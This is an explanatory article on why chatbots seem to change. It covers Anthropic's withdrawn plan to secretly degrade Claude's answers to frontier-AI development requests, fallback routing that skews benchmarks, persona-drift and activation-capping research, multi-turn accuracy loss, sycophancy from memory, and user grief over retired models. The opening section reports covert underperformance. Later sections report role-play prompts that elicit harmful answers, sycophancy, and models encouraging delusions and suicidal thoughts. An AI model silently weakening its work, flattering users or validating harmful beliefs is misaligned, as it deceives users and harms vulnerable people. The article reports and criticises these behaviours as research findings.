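Anthropic originally planned a different safeguard for requests to help build frontier AI, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that spread training over many machines. According to the system card released with Fable 5, Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not know. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's list of possible methods: altering the prompt, adding a vector to the model's activations (the technique used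 in the persona vector experiments), or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up the work of other developers, whose systems might be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but some would ignore that rule. Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic had both safety and commercial motives, and considers both legitimate.

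The secrecy caused an uproar. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the policy researcher Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to worsen answers without telling the user. The article also said, incorrectly, that Anthropic had left the restriction out of its documentation. It was in the system card, though few users would read that far, and nobody would find out when it applied to them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

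Anthropic changed the policy within two days and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with requests about biology. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

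#### Reasons to hide a safeguard, and reasons not to

Anthropic chose secrecy because a notice gives information to everyone who triggers it, including people with bad intentions. A visible safeguard therefore has to be built to withstand deliberate probing, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, so it can be ready sooner and cause fewer false alarms.

Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks the damage to trust outweighs it. If a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but people worry about it in 3%, they worry a hundred times for every real case. A visible switch that triggered ten times as often, in 0.3% of requests, would do less harm because users who saw no switch could trust their answers.

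This argument is particularly strong for anyone trying to judge a chatbot, because hidden weakening adds another possible cause of a poor answer, and asking again won't rule it out. With a visible fallback, the user at least knows which model gave the poor answer.

Mowshowitz also observes, correctly, that every company trains its models in ways that make them worse at some things, without telling anyone. But trained caution affects everybody who asks a similar question, so outside testers have a fair chance of finding it. They could easily miss a safeguard that is triggered only by a few narrow kinds of request.

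The case for secrecy is weaker for ChatGPT's emotional routing, since most people who write about grief or loneliness aren't trying to get around a filter. A notice might upset someone in a crisis, but in his statement, Turley didn't give that as a reason for omitting one.

### Testing a model that hands over questions

Even professional testers had trouble telling which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Fable 5's fallbacks interfered with independent evaluations. In the developer interface, a flagged question produced a refusal unless the tester had turned fallback on. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions automatically, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable.

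When fallback is on, the result is a blend of two models. If f is the share of questions that go to Opus, then:

blended score = (1 − f) × Fable's accuracy + f × Opus's accuracy

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measured a blended score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Opus answered 9% of the questions and Fable answered the rest. Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between about 48% and 58%. The lower figure, (0.53 − 0.09) ÷ 0.91, applies if Opus got all its questions right, and the higher figure, 0.53 ÷ 0.91, applies if Opus got them all wrong.

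The blend also beat Opus 4.8 alone by more than seven points. Opus answered the flagged questions in both cases, so apart from chance, the whole lead must have come from the questions Fable answered. Fallback probably made Fable's advantage look smaller than it was.

Another firm, Vals AI, published two scores for each test. For one, it let Opus answer the flagged questions, and for the other, it counted every refusal as wrong.

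| Test | With Opus as fallback | Refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score fell from 93.18 to 55.56. If Fable was about as accurate on the science questions it answered as the blend was on all of them, it must have refused about 40% (1 − 55.56 ÷ 93.18). The first column is close to what someone using Claude's app would get, and the second to what a developer would get without setting up a fallback. Neither measures the underlying model's science ability. That would have required testing Mythos 5 without its biology safeguards, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

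Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, separates the tasks that Fable finished alone from those in which Opus took part. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate on the tasks involving Opus was 17.6%. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure how much the safeguards lowered performance, because the flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with.

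The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified evaluation on Fable because it did not want to give Anthropic its secret questions. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

A score could also go out of date while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and later brought it back with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on software tasks. Fable's score for debugging from the records that running software produces fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score for connecting pieces of software fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%, and its score on a separate test of work as an agent barely changed. A programmer who used Fable mainly to diagnose faults could therefore have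 found it much worse after its return, while a colleague who used it to build things noticed no change. Mercor attributes the drop to the added safeguards. The pattern of scores fits that explanation, but outsiders can't switch the safeguards off to check.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across its main set of tests. In June, Opus was the fallback on about 8% of tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one long task can contain as many tokens as dozens of short ones.

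## Experiments on how a conversation changes the chatbot

A chatbot's behavior can change during a conversation even when the model and settings stay the same, because each exchange adds to the context. Researchers have tested how this affects a model's character, the quality of its work and its willingness to disagree with the user.

### Finding the default persona inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their method resembles the one for persona vectors, but it compares whole characters instead of single traits:

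1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and oracle.
2. Have the model answer the same 240 questions in each role, 1,200 answers in all. One question asks how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Have another model judge whether each answer really plays the role, and discard those that don't.
4. Average the activations over the remaining answers for each role.
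5. Average the activations for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions, and subtract the average of all the roles.

The result is a direction that the researchers call the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = average for the default persona − average across the roles

The researchers also analysed the roles alone to find the direction along which they differed most. In all three models, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default persona almost at the consultants' end. The main difference between characters, as these models represent them, therefore seems to be how much they resemble an assistant.

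Pushing a model along the axis changed its behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When pushed away from the default, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and when pushed further, it wrote about praying to "the god of the code".

The researchers calculate each reply's position on the axis in the same way as in the earlier flattery example. A high number means the model is close to its default persona. This is only one way to measure the distance. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of role play, builds a similar direction but treats it as a measuring scale rather than the assistant's one true location.

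### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models through four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they invented five users and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user, in case any one model's quirks affected the results.

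The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the range of the default persona. They moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

The researchers also sorted the users' messages by where the next reply landed on the axis.

| Replies stayed near the default after | Replies moved away after |
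|---|---|
| Tasks with clear limits, such as writing a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature ("You're still hedging") |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

#### Does drift simply build up?

A reply's position on the axis seems to depend largely on the latest message, rather than on a steady drift away from the default with every turn. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the replies' positions. The latest message alone gave an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77 for the reply's position, but only 0.10 for the change from the previous reply.

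Both results can be true. Suppose a technical question always puts the reply at 8 on the axis and an emotional message always puts it at 2. If a user sends two technical questions, two emotional messages and another technical question, the replies land at 8, 8, 2, 2 and 8. The latest message predicts every position perfectly, but it is worse at predicting the changes between replies, which are 0, −6, 0 and +6, because the first emotional message is followed by a fall of 6 and the second by no change.

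The model's position therefore depends more on the user's latest message than on any tendency of its own to keep drifting. A therapy-like chat stays far from the default largely because the user keeps sending the kind of messages that moved it there. In one of the researchers' examples, a prompt had made Qwen play a dealer in inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards the default. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

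The earlier conversation still matters, since the other half of the runs did not end in refusal. It also affects the latest message, because a user who gets a dramatic reply may well send a more dramatic message next. The user and the model can therefore escalate together even if earlier turns have little direct effect on the model's replies.

Changes may build up more steadily when an operator assigns a persona in the system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, Li attributed the drift to a decline in the model's attention to the system prompt as the conversation went on.

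#### When drift does harm

A model that has left its default persona isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues had models adopt roles and then asked them harmful questions. The further a model was from its default persona, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon was more harmful.

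In one simulated conversation, a user believed they were awakening an AI, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama was at first cautious about a lonely user's attachment but later encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. As such a conversation goes on, the user may find the chatbot warmer and deeper even though its judgement is getting worse.

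### Keeping a model near its default persona

Lu and colleagues tested a remedy that they call activation capping. While the model writes, software checks how far its activations point towards the default persona. If they point too weakly in that direction, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring them up to a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ (tau) is the minimum position allowed.

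Suppose each list has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2. If h is (3, 1), its position is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This is above the minimum of 2, so nothing changes. If h is (1, 1), its position is 1.4, which is 0.6 too low. The formula adds 0.6 × v and gives (1.36, 1.48), whose position is exactly 2.

The researchers applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ so that a quarter of the positions in their collection of default and role-play answers fell below it. They then gave both models 1,100 prompts telling them to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

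These prompts were deliberate attacks. The evidence on conversations that go wrong without an attack comes from a handful of replayed conversations. With capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress. But the researchers replayed the user's original messages, whereas a real person would have reacted to the new replies. They also chose the best of many settings, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

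The study also doesn't show how today's commercial chatbots drift. The three models were much less capable than the leading ones, and none of them reasoned before answering. AI models played all the users in the main experiment.

More recent evidence suggests that models can drift during coding too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, some with more than a thousand steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift was mainly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Replacing the history with a summary, as Claude's app does in long chats, did not reliably reset it. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, which may be too short to show this drift.

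### Why the same task goes worse over several messages

A conversation can also affect the quality of a model's work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that testers normally give in one message and split them across several. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to collect 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

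If someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt each hour, reaching 60 takes 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours. A model that answers before receiving the melting rate will probably give 3 hours, and this wrong answer then becomes part of the context.

The researchers split the requests for about 600 tasks into pieces. The tasks were of six kinds, including programming, database queries, mathematics and summaries. Fifteen models got each task ten times in each of three forms: the original request, all the pieces as a list in one message, and one piece per message. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the pieces came one at a time, and scores fell by 39% on average. When the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

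#### Lost ability or lost reliability?

An average can fall because the model's best work gets worse or because its bad runs get more common. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues compared a model's ten scores on the same task. They took the 90th percentile, a score near the top of the ten, as its "aptitude". The distance from there down to the 10th percentile was its "unreliability". They illustrate the idea with invented scores:

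| | Good runs | Bad runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Several messages, if ability fell | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| Several messages, if reliability fell | 95 | 30 | 65 |

The real results looked more like the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the pieces were spread over several messages, a model's good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points.

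This split is imprecise because four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, and a model that passes only two runs out of ten gets the same top aptitude score as one that always passes. "Aptitude" on these tasks therefore means that the model can succeed sometimes. Still, the same models did well when they got everything in one message, so the conversation had changed their behaviour, not their capability. A user who has just seen a chatbot fail at a task can't easily tell that it could have done the task well.

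#### What goes wrong

Laban and colleagues found four habits that contributed to the models getting lost. The models answered too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They built on their own earlier wrong answers, which made later answers needlessly long. They relied too heavily on the first and last messages and neglected those in between. They also wrote long replies, which left more room for assumptions. The two reasoning models in the experiment got lost as badly as the others, and their replies were a third longer.

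Setting the temperature to zero made GPT-4o's answers nearly consistent when the task came in one message, but a gap of about 30 points remained between good and bad runs when the task was spread over several messages. Repeating the information helped more. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

| How the user gave the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
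| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the last row, GPT-4o had received the same complete list by the end as in the first row, but it scored 14 points lower because the earlier conversation was still interfering. This supports the researchers' advice in the 2026 version of the paper that when a chat goes wrong, users should ask the chatbot to gather all the requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new chat.

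#### Results for newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. Other researchers have found losses of very different sizes:

- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, used the four pass-or-fail tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 still fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek's V3.2 reasoning model fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.
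- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used all six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3.
- Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on factual questions with a search system to help them. Splitting the question lowered scores by 11.7% on average and made results 47% less reliable.

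The problem has therefore lasted into 2026. It seems to be shrinking, though its size depends heavily on the task. These experiments do not cover the latest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests with more natural follow-up questions also found that chatbots did worse in conversation, but the results are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may simply be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) measured a smaller fall for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. It warns that the grading method may have caused some of the fall, because the judge could not see the evidence a model had gathered for earlier requests. *TurnWise* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing the same model in conversation and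 on single messages, and GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversation.

#### Whose fault is it?

Liu and colleagues argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. The simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption and just adds the next fact, and so seems to accept the assumption. When the researchers had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation helped GPT-4o-mini very little, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

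They also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the user's messages leave out information the model needs. This is less convincing, because by the last message the model has every fact it would have received in a single request. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer split requests as they would answer complete ones. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so training can close most of the gap, at least on tasks like these.

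Because the simulated user is passive, it is hard to say how much worse the chatbot does with real people. Many would reply "No, I forgot to mention the melting", which should help. Others change their minds halfway through or never supply the missing fact. Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, but an attentive user could well do better than the simulated one.

#### The effect of the chatbot's own words

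Li and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier replies cause the problem. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages unchanged but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer.

On the pass-or-fail tasks, removing the old replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, since a rerun can differ even at temperature zero. To check for this, the researchers also reran the final answer with the history unchanged in 40 conversations with the Qwen model, and removing the old replies still helped.

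A model's earlier replies sometimes help it. Removing them helped most when the model had to choose commands for other software, but made results worse in programming, where it probably needed its earlier code. On average, DeepSeek did worse without its old replies, while the other four models did better. It therefore makes sense to start a new chat when the current one has gone wrong, but usually not when it is going well.

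### Memory and agreement

Old conversations can still affect a new chat through memory, which OpenAI said had sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse. Jain, Park and colleagues measured the effect with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot that the researchers had set up with GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, asking whatever they normally would.

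The researchers then had five models answer ten requests for advice, which they based on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

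Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
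| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, a short profile had more effect than the whole history. The profile, unlike the history, came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, that would be good news for operators, because an instruction is easy to change.

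Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini when the researchers filled the context with unrelated, artificial conversations, so part of the effect has nothing to do with the user. A long context alone, or a long run of helpful exchanges, may make these models more agreeable.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies with and without each student's history, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own political views. The history made a difference only when the model could work out the student's politics, improving the match by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

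This experiment shows how two people can honestly disagree about the same chatbot. Gemini might speak frankly about a quarrel with a flatmate to someone who has never used memory, but tell a regular user with a detailed profile that they did nothing wrong. GPT-5.1's results suggest that a model can use a person's history without becoming more flattering. The results don't show how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave with memory switched on today, because the researchers built their own memory profiles and companies have since replaced all five models.

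### Small changes of wording and tone

Jain and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments showing that how a user phrases a question can also change whether a model agrees. Sharma and others found that models often abandoned correct answers when the user merely asked, "Are you sure?" Fanous and others found that models gave in more often when users stated their view in the original question than when they objected afterwards. Wang and others found that models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third.

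A user asking about the collapsed cake is more likely to get a yes to "I think the oven was too cool. Is that why it sank?" than to "My neighbour thinks the oven was too cool. Is that why it sank?" A user who wants an honest diagnosis would do better to ask why cakes sink, without offering a theory. The same findings make "Are you sure?" a poor test of a chatbot's knowledge, because the chatbot may change its answer only because the user questioned it.

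Rewording a request without adding an opinion usually matters less. When Laban and colleagues rewrote requests as plain lists, the larger models performed almost as well, while three smaller or older ones performed 8% to 14% worse. Wording can matter more when the chatbot searches for information first. Handa and Azad found that some search systems gave the model worse evidence after a harmless rephrasing.

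There is less evidence about tone alone. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures moved models away from their default persona while practical questions kept them near it, but these messages differed in subject as well as tone. To isolate tone, researchers would have to make the same request politely, rudely and anxiously, many times each, and compare the replies. Without such a test, someone who finds that a chatbot becomes colder when they are curt can't be sure whether it is reacting to their tone or to the shorter, less detailed requests that tend to go with it.

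## What users report and how they test models for themselves

People who decide that a chatbot has changed have usually noticed something odd, compared a few answers or read that other people felt the same. Few have run an experiment. Their impressions can reflect whether a chatbot suits the person using it, which formal tests leave out. But users choose what to ask, how to judge the answer and whether to tell anyone, and each choice affects what their reports can show.

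### Testing a model on one's own work

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied vibe-testing. They surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered one that felt significantly different from what its scores on standard tests suggested.

The volunteers most often gave models tasks from their own work or compared answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. Vibe-testing is therefore partly an attempt to measure ability.

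We can learn little about ordinary users from the survey, because 94% of the volunteers were AI specialists or other technical people, and 92% used AI every day. The 86% figure also doesn't mean that the scores were wrong, since a model's scores can be correct even if the model is tiresome to work with.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They define vibe-testing as testing in which users choose both the test, including its wording, and the criteria for judging the result. Suppose two people test the same pair of chatbots by asking why a cake collapsed. A parent asks for an explanation that a child could follow and prefers the friendlier answer. A professional baker gives the oven temperature and the recipe, and prefers the answer that identifies the fault fastest. They may pick different winners without either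 making a mistake.

### How the choice of user changes the winner

To see how much these choices matter, the researchers invented four programmers, ranging from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants efficient code and little guidance. They took 100 short problems from MBPP+, a set of coding tests, and gave pairs of models three versions of each problem: the original wording, a version personalised for the programmer, and a neutral rewording that added nothing about the user.

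AI judges then compared the two models' answers from the programmer's point of view. If only one answer passed the problem's automatic tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges compared the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity, and gave more weight to the qualities the programmer cared about. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model also from OpenAI.

| Invented user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Personalised |
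|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original wording didn't indicate who was asking. GPT-5.1 usually gave a concise solution, while GPT-OSS gave a long, tutorial-style explanation. The judges almost always preferred GPT-OSS when judging for the beginner and GPT-5.1 when judging for the developer.

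Correctness decided at most one in ten of these comparisons, and the seven qualities decided the rest. If only one model passed the tests, it won automatically, whoever the user was. GPT-5.1 won only 1% of the time for the intermediate learner, so it was the only correct model on at most about 1% of the problems. GPT-OSS won about 8% of the time for the developer, so it was the only correct model on at most about 8%.

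When both models received personalised prompts that made clear what the user needed, GPT-5.1 did far better with the beginner. Its lead over GPT-OSS with the developer shrank, probably because the prompt led GPT-OSS to answer more briefly. A student who pastes a bare exercise into both models and finds GPT-5.1's answer unhelpful is right about that answer, but might find GPT-5.1 helpful after adding a sentence about what they need.

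Models can react to any change in a prompt, but rewording alone is unlikely to explain the jump from 3% to 77%. Adding a neutral phrase such as "Perform the following task:" barely changed the results. The personalised prompts were also longer, though, and added context and constraints. The experiment can't show which of these differences caused the jump.

The effect also depended on which models were compared. Against GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner rose from 9% to 94%. A larger Qwen model beat a smaller one 54% of the time with the beginner, whether or not the prompt was personal.

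The judging is the weakest part of the experiment. AI models rewrote the prompts and picked the winners, and two of the judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS, were also among the models being compared. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but only eight of the comparisons used personalised prompts. Agreement on those eight was low, and the researchers call that result inconclusive. There is fairly good evidence that different users should prefer different answers to the same prompt. The size of the jump to 77% is much less certain, since it may partly reflect the AI judges' biases.

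### Different personalities for different tasks

One person may also want different things from a chatbot at different times. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 paid participants a chatbot with eight five-position sliders for personality traits such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. Participants could set all eight before a conversation and then change one with each message.

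The researchers used three kinds of conversation. In the first, the participant was anxious about a deadline and wanted information on handling stress. In the second, the participant wanted emotional support after a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich. In the third, the participant had to lead a team with one idle and one stubborn member, and wanted feedback on how to do it.

Participants' preferred settings differed between these situations, but they generally wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and decent. They liked having control, found the chatbot more human-like and reported trusting it more. They did not trust it more because the model was more capable, since GPT-4.1 wrote all the replies and the sliders changed only its instructions.

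Participants had come to try the sliders, so they had a reason to move them. The situations were invented, and the study took about an hour. People who choose a setting for their own chatbot may leave it alone for months.

### What GPT-4o's users wanted to keep

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Protests began within hours of the removal, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

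*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled its themes. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both.

Some users separated character from ability. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," in a post that compared GPT-5 to clever but unpleasant people. Others described GPT-5 as less creative and less reliable on complex tasks, or said they had spent a long time learning how to get good results from GPT-4o. A better model could still leave these users worse off for a while, because their prompts and routines were built around the old one.

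The percentages are shares of posts, not of people. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and 59% of the posts fitted none of Lai's themes. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The percentages therefore don't show that 27% of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o, or that attachment was twice as common among them as practical dependence.

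Many of the protesters objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai argues that losing this choice turned private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. The statistical evidence is an association between wording about lost choice and wording about rights. Complaining that a company took away your choice is already close to complaining about rights, so the association doesn't show that one led to the other. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o doesn't settle the question either, because it gave people back both the choice and the model.

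Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and using GPT-4o mini to classify them. People's reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the relationship they had built with it through long use and the belief that its replacements were inadequate. They also wrote about how the model had changed while it was still available. Wu searched for the same hashtag, so the larger sample has the same bias towards people who wanted GPT-4o back, but it does show that the campaign was more than a week of shock at a new interface.

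#### Were the newer models colder?

Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes that description. It also suggests that the protests were a reaction to losing an attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

Some users who objected to GPT-5 complained about the quality of its work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, paraphrases someone who used GPT-4o to critique fiction. This user said that GPT-4o caught symbolism and irony without being asked, whereas GPT-5 pretended to have read a story that it hadn't. The complaint could be mistaken, but someone could test it by giving both models the same stories. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which examines comments in Japanese and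 English, quotes one commenter who had lost "a companion" and another who found the new model's performance uneven and sometimes better than before.

A model can also feel colder without being less empathetic by a clinician's standards. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4o. Someone used to long, chatty replies could take a short one as a lack of interest, even if it was just as kind.

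### Grief after an update

For some people, a change in a chatbot's character feels like a bereavement. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues on the companionship app Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role play in February 2023 and on ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to the two products, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

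| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

Users of Replika and ChatGPT wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". The researchers counted words, so these figures don't measure rates of illness.

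A rise in negative posts can also exaggerate how many people changed their minds. Suppose a community writes 100 posts in the month before an update, and 20 of them are negative. In the following month the other 80 posts stay the same, but the number of negative posts doubles to 40:

40 ÷ (80 + 40) ≈ 33%

That matches the rise for ChatGPT. The 20 extra posts could come from 20 newly unhappy people or from a few who posted repeatedly.

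De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and can't say how much their circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, explain their reactions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), an earlier paper, acknowledges that comparing posts from before and after the update can't prove that it caused the change. But the timing makes the update by far the most likely cause. The researchers also ran an experiment on a wider group of companion app users, but it used a hypothetical update.

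Another of the team's studies suggests that grief is a better word for this than disappointment. For *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their AI companion and other things, such as a favourite app, a car or a pet. Users expected losing the companion to disappoint them about as much as other losses. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet more than the companion.

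Replika users made these predictions about a product designed for companionship, so they don't apply to somebody who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets. Strong attachment also doesn't show that a model was good for its users, as GPT-4o's poorer results in OpenAI's comparison of difficult conversations suggest.

### Three complaints from 2026

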